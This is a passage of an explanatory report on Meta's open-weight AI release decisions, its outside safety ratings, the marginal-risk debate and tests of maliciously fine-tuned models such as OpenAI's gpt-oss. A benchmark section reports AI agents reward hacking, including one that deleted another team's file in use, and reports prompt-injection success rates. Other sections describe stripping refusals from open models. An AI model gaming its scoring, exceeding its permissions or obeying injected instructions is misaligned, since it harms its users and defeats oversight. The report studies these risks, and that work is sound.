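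The danger can also decrease over time. Companies fix software flaws, so a model that could break into many networks one year may be much less useful to hackers five years later. Defences against biological weapons probably improve more slowly.

So this premise matters more the closer a model is to a dangerous level of capability when its developer publishes it. The developer could leave a safety margin. If later techniques typically improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would, the developer could ask whether a model trained with five times the computation would still be safe. But several techniques can be combined, and no one knows what people will invent in the next ten years, so a cautious developer would want a larger margin.

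### Three positions on release

People who accept all four premises can still disagree about what Meta should have done.

The strictest position is that publishing weights is wrong at any level of capability. The slogan of the 2023 protest sounds closest to this view, because every release is irreversible. The best argument for it is that no test can anticipate later improvements, so no developer can show that a model will stay safe. But this argument would also have ruled out publishing GPT-2, and it ignores evidence that a model is very far from being dangerous. The position is also the least useful objection to Meta, since nothing Meta learned about a model could count in favour of releasing it.

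A second view is that release is wrong above some level of capability. Hinton's comparison was about large models, and the index's reviewers criticised Meta for publishing the weights of its frontier models. This view follows most naturally from the four premises, because the second and fourth become much more worrying as models improve.

Meta accepted this view in principle. Under its 2025 framework, it would hold back a model that gave significant uplift towards a catastrophe until it had reduced the risk. Meta and these critics therefore disagreed about where the limit should be and who should set it. The critics thought Meta's models might reach a dangerous level without the company noticing, or that Meta had set the limit too high, and they didn't want the company that benefits from a release to decide alone.

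Even independent experts find it hard to say when a model becomes too dangerous for its weights to be published. CFG compares two reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies of Sciences and one from the RAND Corporation. Both found that current AI could not create a biological threat without considerable human expertise. But the National Academies focused on specialised biological design tools and gave a fairly calm account, while RAND focused on general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. Readers of only one report could reach very different conclusions about how soon to stop publishing weights, depending on which they read.

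The third position is that release is acceptable after a stricter assessment. This was CFG's main view, and the senators' complaint about the lack of a meaningful risk assessment also fits it. On this view, better evidence could have justified releasing some models. Improved elicitation, more informative uplift trials and an independent review would all have helped.

In 2025, OpenAI said it would test its planned open-weight model against its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and then delayed the release over safety concerns. CFG welcomed this as a possible precedent but objected that OpenAI was still applying its own rules with no outside oversight. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss-120b, that August.

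The last two positions can lead to the same decision about a particular model. For a model like Muse Spark, which Meta thought had probably reached high risk before safeguards, a supporter of stricter assessment would ask for proof that people couldn't remove the safeguards. No developer can currently provide that proof with much confidence, so this supporter would also keep the weights private. For a weaker model such as Llama 2, both positions might well allow release.

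### Tiered release

CFG proposes that the degree of openness should depend on how well a developer has demonstrated safety. There would be several kinds of access:

- **Open download** for most models, including many existing ones that a credible assessment would probably classify as low-risk.
- **Vetted download** for models that exceed a safety threshold but would be valuable to science. Only approved researchers could get the weights, much as health databases such as the UK Biobank limit access to sensitive data.
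- **Sandboxed access**, in which researchers experiment with a model inside a controlled environment but never hold the weights.
- **No open access** for models too dangerous for any of these arrangements. CFG accepts that this may eventually exclude most of the world from some models.

The advantage of this system is that it treats small language models and frontier models differently. CFG found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models on Hugging Face, a large repository of AI models, were about 400 times the size of others.

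Vetting the people who download the weights lowers the chance that a criminal gets them, but one careless or dishonest researcher can make the release irreversible. Meta released the first LLaMA this way in 2023, and it leaked within about a week. Sandboxed access addresses this weakness better because the weights never leave the developer's control, though researchers lose some freedom to alter the model.

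CFG also leaves the hardest part, setting the thresholds, largely to government AI safety institutes working with specialists. This is reasonable for a policy proposal, but nobody can use it to work out which tier Llama 4 belonged in.

No country or company can make the system work alone, either. CFG points out that a developer can withhold a model it considers too dangerous while a competitor freely publishes a similar one. Defenders of open release conclude instead that a new release adds little risk when comparable models are already available.

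### A test of open models as agents

In December 2026, new results seemed to strengthen the case against open models. The safety company Gray Swan launched a public record of how leading models behave in tests, with 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open models had fared worst.

In one benchmark, Gray Swan gave each AI agent 25 scenarios to measure reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring system through a shortcut without properly doing the task. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, compared with 0.8% for the best closed model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

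But the headline is misleading for this benchmark. The two models that cheated most often, Grok 4.7 (50.9% of runs) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%), were both closed. Some of Google's newer Gemini 4 models cheated in up to 19.5% of runs, so at least one open model cheated less often than a current closed one.

This argument fits prompt injection better. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page, to make the agent work against its user. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed as 94.3% for Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% for Moonshot's open Kimi K3.1 Pro, but only 2.3% for the closed Gemini 4 Argon.

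None of these results is for a Meta model, so they are not direct evidence about Llama or Muse Spark. The recent models featured in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* come from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and press accounts of the open models name Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot. The tracker's list of changes for 2 December includes "Meta credit on Reward Hacking" but doesn't explain what the credit was for.

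They also concern a different danger from the one Meta's critics usually had in mind. A company that downloads Nemotron may be the victim of a prompt injection, whereas the case against open release is mostly about people who deliberately misuse a model. Irreversibility still matters a little, because Nvidia can publish a more resistant version but can't replace the copies companies are already running.

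The comparison also doesn't show that openness caused the poor scores, because the models came from different developers with different budgets and training methods. To find out, Gray Swan could test the same weights twice, once as a plain download and once behind a developer's filters and monitoring.

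## How Meta and open-source advocates answered

Meta has said little publicly about its outside ratings. The company and its allies have instead made a general case for publishing model weights, which responds to critics of open release but mostly doesn't address criticisms of Meta's testing.

### Replies to the ratings

In 2024, the Future of Life Institute sent companies an 85-question survey for its first AI Safety Index. Meta replied with an email containing five links: two blog posts about safety work on Llama 3, the Llama 3 paper, CyberSecEval 3 and an open letter by Mark Zuckerberg. The email began "In the interim", suggesting a fuller answer might follow, but the institute published nothing more from the company.

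Meta's reply was ordinary, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind also sent only links and OpenAI declined to share anything. But it left unanswered some questions that applied to Meta more than to any other company. One was how a company that plans to open-source very capable systems will stop criminals or hostile states from using them for cyberattacks or bioterrorism. Another was whether the company had set a level of risk above which it would not release weights. xAI answered the second question, naming the abilities of an expert virologist and attacks on critical infrastructure. Meta answered it two months after the index came out, when its first framework ruled out releasing a high-risk model.

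The institute lowered the transparency grade by one step for companies that did not engage with the survey. If Meta received this penalty, its overall score fell by at most about 0.05 points, too little to explain its last place.

| Rating | What Meta gave the raters | What Meta told the press |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, December 2024 | Five links | No reply to TIME |
| AI Safety Index, July 2025 | Nothing | No comment in TIME's article |
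| SaferAI, July 2025 | SaferAI used only published frameworks | No comment in TIME's article |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Nothing | No immediate reply, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | A completed survey | No comment in Axios's article |

Meta was often not the only company that did not respond. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also did not respond when TIME asked for comment on the 2024 grades. In July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Anthropic and Google DeepMind also did not answer the survey, and Anthropic still ranked first. TIME's article that month quoted Google DeepMind's objection to SaferAI's ratings but nobody from Meta, although SaferAI had just raised Meta's score from 14% to 22%.

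In December 2025, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, that Meta was now the only one of the five American companies that had not answered the survey. The same week, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) listed Meta among six companies that had not immediately responded to requests for comment.

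Meta cooperated with Stanford's raters in both 2024 and 2025. Stanford CRFM reports that all nine companies scored in both years prepared their own transparency reports in 2024, and that only Anthropic and Mistral left the work to Stanford's team in 2025. Meta's score still fell by 29 points, so a refusal to cooperate can't explain the drop.

Meta also answered one technical criticism directly by accepting in CyberSecEval 3 that its earlier hacking tests had given models no tools. This was more useful than a press statement would have been, because it concerned a specific test and readers could check it.

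### The answers Meta gave in 2026

Meta's survey answers, which the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, are the closest the company has come to answering the index. In them, Meta gives facts about its practices but doesn't contest any earlier grade.

The institute asked Meta whether independent organisations had tested its best public model for dangerous capabilities before release. The survey instructions still listed Llama 4 Maverick as that model, but Meta was almost certainly describing Muse Spark, whose report it linked to elsewhere in the survey. Meta said yes and named eight organisations. According to Meta, Apollo Research had examined deception, loss of control and whether the model could detect that it was being tested. Irregular had run hacking evaluations, Scale AI and Handshake AI had tested resistance to harmful requests and jailbreaks, and Deloitte, Faculty AI,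 SecureBio and Frontier Design had worked on biological risks.

This was a clear improvement on Llama 4, for which the institute had found no outside testers. But under the question's definition, an independent organisation has no financial or governance ties to the developer, so Scale AI does not qualify. Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025 and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. The four organisations working on biology also helped with threat modelling, designing tests and interpreting results. Such help can improve a test, but it is hard to judge a test independently after helping to design it.

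A follow-up question covered these ties. OpenAI and Google DeepMind described theirs, including payments and free use of their models. Meta seems to have left the question blank, along with one about whether testers could publish their findings without its approval.

Some of the other answers were more reassuring. Meta seems to have given at least one tester a version of the model without safety filters or refusal training, which testers need to measure its abilities. Google DeepMind, by comparison, had switched off only the filters. Meta also said it had released the same version that went through its final safety evaluations.

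Meta chose "substantially implemented" to describe its safety framework, meaning that most of the promised processes were in operation. It named none of the remaining processes in response to the form's follow-up question about which they were and when they would be in operation. Meta also said it was developing a way for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wished. The reports would go to an internal governance group, the director of alignment and risk, and the chief AI officer, whose own teams might be at fault.

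Tegmark told Axios that the growing number of responses "shows that they care" (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). That may be true, but Meta also had more to report in 2026 than a year earlier.

### Mistral's complaint about the index

Mistral, which finished last in the 2026 grades, told Axios that the index's approach penalises open-source developers. It argued that businesses using its open-weight models can add whatever safety controls their situation requires. It also warned of "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

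Mistral has a point about the fine-tuning indicator in Current Harms, because no developer of a downloadable model can do well on it with present techniques. But this doesn't explain Mistral's overall grade. Even if the panel had given the company a C for Current Harms (2.0 points), its overall score would have risen from 0.33 to at most 0.66, which is still an F.

Mistral also got an F for its safety framework, because it had not published one, and it did not answer the survey. A company can publish a framework and answer a survey and still release its weights. Z.ai and Alibaba, which also publish weights, scored 0.88 and 0.87, above xAI's 0.65.

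The argument about business customers is sound but limited. A bank can build controls suited to its own work, and may do it better than a distant developer, but someone who wants to misuse the model will not install any.

### Zuckerberg's and LeCun's case for openness

Meta's fullest defence of open release is Zuckerberg's letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published with Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. Much of it is about business. Zuckerberg argues that developers can adapt an open model to their own data and don't have to depend on a supplier that might raise prices or change the rules. He says Meta can give Llama away because it doesn't make its money by selling access to models, and that it wants to avoid depending on a rival's technology.

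On safety, Zuckerberg separated accidental harm from deliberate misuse. He expected open models to cause less accidental harm because many people can examine them, as they do with open-source software. He wrote that the risk of deliberate misuse should be judged against what someone could quickly find through a search engine. He accepted that future models might let individuals create new kinds of harm. To counter this, he proposed giving everyone access to similar models, so that governments and large institutions, with far more computing power, could keep small groups in check.

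The letter's argument that defenders with more computing power would win works best where both sides use the same tool on the same problem. A software company can run a model over its own code and fix the flaws before a criminal finds them. Biology is much harder for defenders, because a government with a thousand times as many chips as a terrorist still has to make and deliver vaccines. The letter offers no evidence that defenders would win in each of the domains Meta later put in its framework.

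Zuckerberg also argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, whose spies could steal the weights, and would mainly hurt the United States and its allies. He may be right about China, but fraudsters and small terrorist cells usually can't steal weights from a large company, so keeping the weights private would still exclude most of the people Meta's critics worry about.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, put more weight on the danger of concentrated power. He expected people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and thought it dangerous for a few companies to control those assistants. In October 2023 he told Tegmark on X that if campaigns about AI risk succeeded, they would cause a catastrophe of their own, in which "a small number of companies will control AI". He also thought language models were nowhere near human intelligence,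 and joked that researchers should first have some idea how to design a system smarter than a house cat.

The argument about power is serious, and the index's own reviewers gave Meta some credit for it. But people who download Llama still depend on a large company to train the next version, and Meta can stop publishing its models at any time.

LeCun's view of language models is a weaker defence of Meta's testing. A model can lack common sense and still explain a laboratory procedure to an amateur, so only tests can establish how much it helps. In 2026 Meta itself concluded that Muse Spark had probably reached high chemical and biological risk before safeguards were applied.

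### Benefits in the balance

In its 2025 framework, Meta wrote that it would consider benefits as well as risks when deciding how to release any model below the critical level. It admitted that both are hard to quantify. Access to advanced models helps scientists, for example, but nobody can easily put a value on their research. Meta accepted that the judgment would be partly subjective.

Critics are concerned that Meta itself counts the benefits, while most of the people who would suffer from a disaster have no say. Few would object to counting benefits at all, since regulators do the same when they approve a medicine.

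The passage is also hard to reconcile with Meta's rule against releasing a high-risk model, which has no exception for very useful models. The two are compatible if benefits can't excuse a high risk and only affect which safeguards Meta chooses, or how it releases a model already at the moderate level. Benefits also can't make up for a poor test, because a company that underestimates the risk will get the balance wrong even if it values the benefits correctly.

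### The marginal-risk argument

The most careful version of Zuckerberg's comparison with search engines comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that anyone who calls open models dangerous should provide evidence of the marginal risk, and they set out six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
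2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Produce evidence of how much open models add.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Advocates of open release argue that a would-be attacker already has the internet and closed chatbots, and that obstacles such as email filters and the difficulty of laboratory work remain whichever model the attacker uses. They say nobody has shown that open models add much to what attackers can already do, and that defenders can use the models too. They conclude that a release does little harm and brings large benefits.

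Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from automated discovery of software flaws to be fairly low, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. But they concluded that open image models had worsened the problem of fake sexual images of real people, and that defences were poor. For most kinds of misuse, they found the existing research too incomplete to judge the added risk.

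Critics can accept the six steps and still reject Meta's use of them. Their simplest reply, which concerns the fourth step, is that a lack of evidence that open models add much risk does not show that they add little, especially when the available tests are weak. Since a developer can't take back published weights, publishing a dangerous model may do far more harm than delaying a safe one.

They can also object to the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues ask how large the risk was without open models, but Meta's framework defined uplift by comparison with people who have the internet, textbooks and "existing AI models", so each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every model in a series made an amateur a tenth more likely to succeed than the previous model did, a developer might call each increase insignificant, but after ten releases the chance of success would be about 2.6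 times what it was.

SaferAI's objection to Meta's highest threshold, that it would not stop Meta if a rival's model were equally dangerous, concerns the same weakness.

Meta's defenders answer part of the criticism by arguing that if a comparable model is already on thousands of computers, one company withholding its own protects almost nobody. That was a reasonable argument for Code World Model, which performed about as well as models that anyone could already download. It applied less well to Llama 3.1 405B, which was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Meta could compare it with closed models, but closed-model developers could still block users and add safeguards.

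### What the US government concluded in 2024

Open-source advocates also had some support from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on technology policy. President Biden had ordered a study of powerful models with publicly available weights, and the agency published it as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* on 30 July 2024, a week after Llama 3.1 came out.

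NTIA also assessed marginal risk. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time, but did not rule out restrictions in the future either. It advised the government to collect evidence about the risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and be ready to act, which could include restricting access to some models.

NTIA's advice to wait was a setback for people who wanted immediate limits on releases like Llama. But NTIA was considering whether the government should intervene, not endorsing Meta's tests, and inadequate tests would not necessarily justify a ban. The advice also depended on someone monitoring the risks. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, although a federal centre, CAISI, still evaluates some companies' models. NTIA based its conclusion on the evidence available in mid-2024, so it is little help in judging whether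 a company could safely publish the best models of 2026.

### Meta's refusal of the European code

Meta was more outspoken about regulation than about ratings. It lobbied for open-source exemptions from the EU's AI Act in 2022 and 2023, according to the Future of Life Institute. On 18 July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced that Meta would not sign the EU's new code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act.

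Kaplan argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He also said it would slow the development of advanced AI in Europe and hold back businesses that build on it. He cited a letter in which more than forty large European companies had recently asked for a delay to the rules.

The safety chapter of the code Meta refused to sign covers several things that raters had found missing at the company. Signatories with the most capable models promise to draw out those models' full abilities during tests, report how they reached their conclusions and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators.

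Other companies' decisions weaken Meta's case. Google signed despite expressing similar worries about Europe's competitiveness. Mistral signed too, so releasing open-weight models evidently doesn't prevent a company from signing. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta could have done the same if it mainly disliked the rules on copyright or documentation. Kaplan didn't identify any testing requirement as unreasonable, so critics of Meta's evaluations have nothing specific to answer in his statement. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

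### Whether outsiders can do the testing

In its 2025 framework, Meta said it expected independent assessment of its open models to improve both the models and the science of evaluation. If that is right, weak tests at Meta would matter less, because other people could run better ones.

Outsiders who have a model's weights can fine-tune it, examine its internal workings and repeat experiments as often as they can afford, which invited testers often can't do. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey ranked direct access to a model's weights or internal activations as the highest of five levels of tester access. Meta's answer for its closed model, Muse Spark, was two levels lower. Anyone who downloaded Llama 3 therefore had deeper access than the organisations Meta invited to test Muse Spark.

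Researchers also don't need a company's permission to publish what they find in open-weight models, even if the results are embarrassing. OpenAI said in the same survey that results from testing before release are confidential and need its approval to be published, although testers can freely publish what they find once the model is out. The researchers who cheaply removed Llama 2's refusals showed how valuable it can be to publish without a company's approval.

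Zuckerberg's comparison of open AI models to open-source software relies on users being able to install a correction when someone finds a flaw. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued that the comparison works less well for AI, partly because flaws in a model are harder to correct and developers can't make everyone use the corrected version. If a published model gives good advice on making a weapon, people who want that advice will keep the old copy even after Meta releases a corrected one.

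There is also no guarantee that anyone will run the necessary tests. Although many researchers can try a public benchmark over a weekend, far fewer can recruit the volunteers and biosecurity specialists needed for a proper uplift trial, and Meta can't assume that a university will pay for one.

Outside scrutiny is most useful for Meta's next release decision. If independent researchers find that Llama 3 is better at hacking than Meta had thought, Meta can improve its tests before it releases Llama 4. This requires Meta to track its models after release. In the same framework, Meta listed better methods for monitoring open models as a subject for future research.

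Meta could get many of the benefits of openness earlier by letting outside researchers test and fine-tune a model on Meta's computers for a few months before it publishes the weights. The researchers would have less freedom than with a private copy, but Meta could still act on what they found. Its framework already allowed staged release and limited release to trusted partners. However, the first model for which Meta is known to have arranged large-scale outside testing was Muse Spark, which it could have withdrawn at any time.

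## Whether Meta had to test altered versions of its models

Zach Stein-Perlman objected that the test results in Meta's preparedness report on Code World Model, its small open-weight coding model, may not hold for versions that other people retrain. A company that keeps a model's weights private can reasonably test the version its customers will use, but once it publishes the weights, people will also use retrained versions.

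The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* left out malicious fine-tuning, assuming that people misusing the model are not experts in language models. Meta's staff said they intended to explore it with future open models, and cited OpenAI, which had published a study of such fine-tuning in August 2025.

Stein-Perlman replied that the person who misuses a model need not be the person who alters it. One skilled person can remove a model's refusals or train it in dangerous skills, then publish the new weights for anyone to use.

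He was otherwise fairly positive and thought this was the best evaluation report Meta had published. He accepted that mediocre tests may be good enough when a company claims only that its model is weaker than models people can already download. He didn't know whether fine-tuning would have changed any of Meta's results and took the sentence mainly as a sign that Meta was confused about the risk.

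### One expert can supply everyone else

People share altered models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI study that Meta cited, gives an example descended from Llama. DeepSeek had taught a small Llama model to reason, and someone else then published an "uncensored" version of the result. People can download and use that version without knowing how either group made its changes.

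Meta's assumption holds for most users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many people lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, but that highly motivated malicious actors are a concern. If even a few of them share their altered models, others can use those models without having to remove the safeguards themselves.

Concordia AI and Z.ai made the same point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a year after Meta's report. They sorted potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and warned that the more capable groups can prepare a model for the less capable ones. They concluded that a developer should judge an open model by what a well-resourced actor could make it do through fine-tuning, and a closed model by what it can do as deployed. Z.ai publishes the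 weights of its own models, so this standard didn't come only from opponents of open release.

The argument is stronger for removing refusals than for adding skills. Many people find refusals annoying, so someone will probably share a version without them. Fewer people would train a model for biological attacks, and those who did might keep it to themselves. But Wallace and colleagues point out that a model could pick up dangerous skills as a by-product of harmless training in science or cybersecurity, and people who do such training have ordinary reasons to publish their models.

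### Which of Meta's results retraining could change

Removing refusals only reveals abilities the model already has, so it matters for any test where the model scored badly because it declined to answer. Training the model in new skills can raise its scores even on tests it never refused.

| Meta's result | If someone removes the refusals | If someone trains in new skills |
|---|---|---|
| How often Llama 2 gave a violating answer | No longer applies | May change, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals |
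| Llama 3's uplift trials | Too low if the tested version refused some requests | Could be too low |
| Code World Model's biology scores | Probably little change, because refusals were rare | Could rise |
| Code World Model's hacking scores | Could rise if the model had held back | Could rise |
| Code World Model's rank among open models | Changes if some models had refused more than others | Changes if some models gain more than others |

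In the hacking tests, Meta's staff saw models describe how to solve a challenge without trying it. They suspected that safety training might be responsible, and wrote that a fuller evaluation would include malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one of the three comparison models, solved none of the hardest challenges, and the staff noticed several of these "soft refusals" from it.

If gpt-oss held back, its score was too low and made Code World Model look stronger by comparison, which would work against Meta's conclusion. If Code World Model held back, the error would favour Meta.

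The scores seem to support Meta's conclusion more strongly for biology than for hacking. Code World Model scored about 17 points below gpt-oss on both a virology test and a test about dangerous human pathogens. Retraining would have had to improve it a great deal just to match an unretrained gpt-oss. On the Cybench hacking challenges, it solved only one fewer problem than gpt-oss, so even a small improvement could have put it ahead.

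A better defence than the one Meta gave is that other people can retrain the comparison models too. Stein-Perlman himself suggested that new dangerous skills might not matter much for this reason. This defence assumes that Code World Model would gain no more than the others from the same effort, which Meta did not test. Retraining Code World Model also takes much less memory than retraining Qwen3-Coder, because it has 32 billion parameters and Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion. Code World Model could therefore be the most convenient model to alter even if it scores no higher than its rivals.

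### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made nearly the opposite assumption about attackers. Before it released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars. This attacker couldn't build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on a finished one.

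The researchers then did what an attacker might do. They made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests, and found that it kept its general abilities. They also used OpenAI's training system to make versions that were as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, and gave them tools such as a web browser. They did not release any of these versions.

They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" threshold in its safety framework. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

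Retraining made a large difference in biology. On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the approximate expert baseline of 20%. A company that tested only the released version could have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the knowledge to answer.

The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after extra training on that task. It beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by a single point. In tests run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

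The special training barely changed the model's hacking ability. The specially trained version did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and no version could complete a simulated network attack unaided. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It had also already been trained extensively to use tools, and most of its remaining failures were general, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early.

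OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model was below the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological risk that other open models already posed, and OpenAI published the weights.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the browser, which are the cheaper parts of the test. Outsiders had already removed Llama 2's refusals cheaply, and Meta could make a refusal-free version more easily than outsiders could. It could have made one for every release and reserved the expensive training in dangerous skills for models near a threshold or ahead of other open models.

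### What reviewers said about OpenAI's test

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods before the release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company received 22 recommendations and acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent.

METR (2025) published its own account that October. It had made 17 of the recommendations, six of them urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones. The remaining one was to give clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but would not share them or its reasoning. Outsiders can therefore see that retrained gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but can't check how close either model was to the High threshold.

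METR's terms were also narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could implement within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether it should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one passage about an earlier draft, but said its conclusions had not changed.

METR noted in a footnote that OpenAI's test did not cover attackers with more resources than the one OpenAI had imagined, a concern similar to Stein-Perlman's complaint about Meta. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. OpenAI had allowed for a far more capable attacker than Meta had, but it too left out some people who could do the difficult retraining and share the results.

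Wallace and colleagues acknowledged other limits. Their training data was fairly small, and better tools might have brought out more of gpt-oss's abilities. They also did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated the worst those models could do. That error would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, so it does not undermine their conclusion that the added risk was small.

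Casper and colleagues identify a more general problem, the lack of an agreed way to run these tests. Results can depend on the training data and settings, and people can alter a model in ways other than fine-tuning. A "worst-case" test shows only the worst result one team could produce in the time it had, but it is still much better evidence about a downloadable model than a test of the released version alone.

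### No such test for Llama

Meta does not appear to have published a test of a maliciously fine-tuned Llama model. Casper and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Meta may have run such tests privately, but in its report on Code World Model, which came out after Llama 4, it described malicious fine-tuning as something to explore in future.

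Wallace and colleagues cite the Llama 3 paper as an example of judging an open model by how often the released version refuses unsafe requests. This is a little unfair, because Meta also ran two uplift trials. Meta came closest to testing an altered version when it used a refusal-free Llama 3 model in its phishing test, but that test did not show what someone could add through further training.

Other developers mostly did the same as Meta. Casper and colleagues checked the documents for ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, including ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, but not Llama. Only OpenAI had reported testing a version altered for harm. Z.ai, which later helped write the framework that calls for such tests, had not mentioned one for its GLM-4.5 model.

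The AI Safety Index doesn't capture the difference between Meta and OpenAI on this point. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) records that neither Llama 4 Maverick nor gpt-oss had safeguards built to survive tampering. The indicator covers whether safeguards would hold, so it gives a company no credit for finding out what happens when they fail.

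The missing test probably mattered little for Code World Model, which was small and no better than its rivals on most tests. Concordia AI and Z.ai would also allow lighter checks for models well below the frontier.

Testing altered versions mattered more for Llama 3.1 405B, which probably had no equal among open models when it was released. Meta relied instead on its finding of no significant uplift. That finding is about the model's own abilities, so it is more sensitive to later improvements.

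The small hacking gains from retraining gpt-oss aren't very reassuring about Llama 3 either. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily in reasoning and tool use, which left less for an attacker to add. Llama had more room to improve, as DeepSeek showed when it greatly improved Llama 3.3's mathematical ability.

Meta has since adopted rules that could close the gap. In its 2026 framework, Meta says its risk assessments typically use a version of the model from before safety mitigations, which should keep refusals from hiding the model's capabilities. It also says it will consider how a model's capabilities "might be enhanced", which could cover fine-tuning. Meta has promised to update a closed model's preparedness report if it later publishes the model's weights.

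### A problem with testing that depends on access to the weights

Stein-Perlman's objection concerns assessment, because Meta could have addressed it by testing a retrained version of Code World Model and still published the weights. If retraining had hardly changed the scores, little of his objection would have remained.

But Meta could also have avoided most of the problem by keeping the weights private. Other criticisms would apply to a closed model too. For example, CyberSecEval 2 would still have been misleading because it lacked a debugger.

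Someone who steals a closed model's weights can alter and share them just as if the developer had published them. Testing the model as customers use it would provide little information about this danger.

In *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* (2024), Stein-Perlman recommended that all developers, including those that keep their weights private, test their models with fine-tuning and use versions that don't refuse requests. He also advised them to run tests during training, because someone could steal the weights before release. He wrote that how hard developers should try to elicit capabilities depends partly on whether the threat is ordinary misuse or a stolen or leaked model.

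Meta's assumption about unskilled misusers would be even harder to defend if the weights were stolen. A group that can steal weights from a large AI company probably has experts or can hire them. But it may want to keep the model for itself, and then far fewer people would get the altered version than after an open release. That difference would largely disappear if the group posted the weights online, as happened with the first LLaMA.

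A closed developer also needs to know what an altered version of its model could do, because its weights could be stolen. A bad result is a reason for it to spend more on preventing theft, whereas for a developer planning to release its weights, it is a reason not to publish, since publication makes it certain that outsiders will have them. Meta's 2026 framework similarly uses the risk level Meta assigns before safeguards to determine what security it must have in place before it can consider deployment.

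Some closed developers also let customers fine-tune their models without releasing the weights. By late 2025 Google offered this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model at the time, and OpenAI offered it for GPT-4.1. Casper and colleagues note that several demonstrations of how to undermine a model's safety training used such services. Google and OpenAI therefore have a reason to test retrained versions even if nobody steals their weights. However, they can inspect the training data that customers upload and withdraw a retrained model that turns out to be dangerous.

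## Which criticisms remained once Meta kept its best model closed

In spring 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its strongest model at the time, and kept the weights private. Objections to open release did not apply to that model, but critics of Meta's tests could judge from the new report whether the tests had improved.

### Sorting the criticisms

The complaints about Meta differ in whether they would still apply if the model were closed and whether Meta could answer them by running a better test.

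| Criticism | Does it apply to a closed model? | Would a better test answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's hacking tests gave models no tools and no room to reason | Yes | Yes |
| Meta reported no tests of AI research ability or scheming | Yes | Yes |
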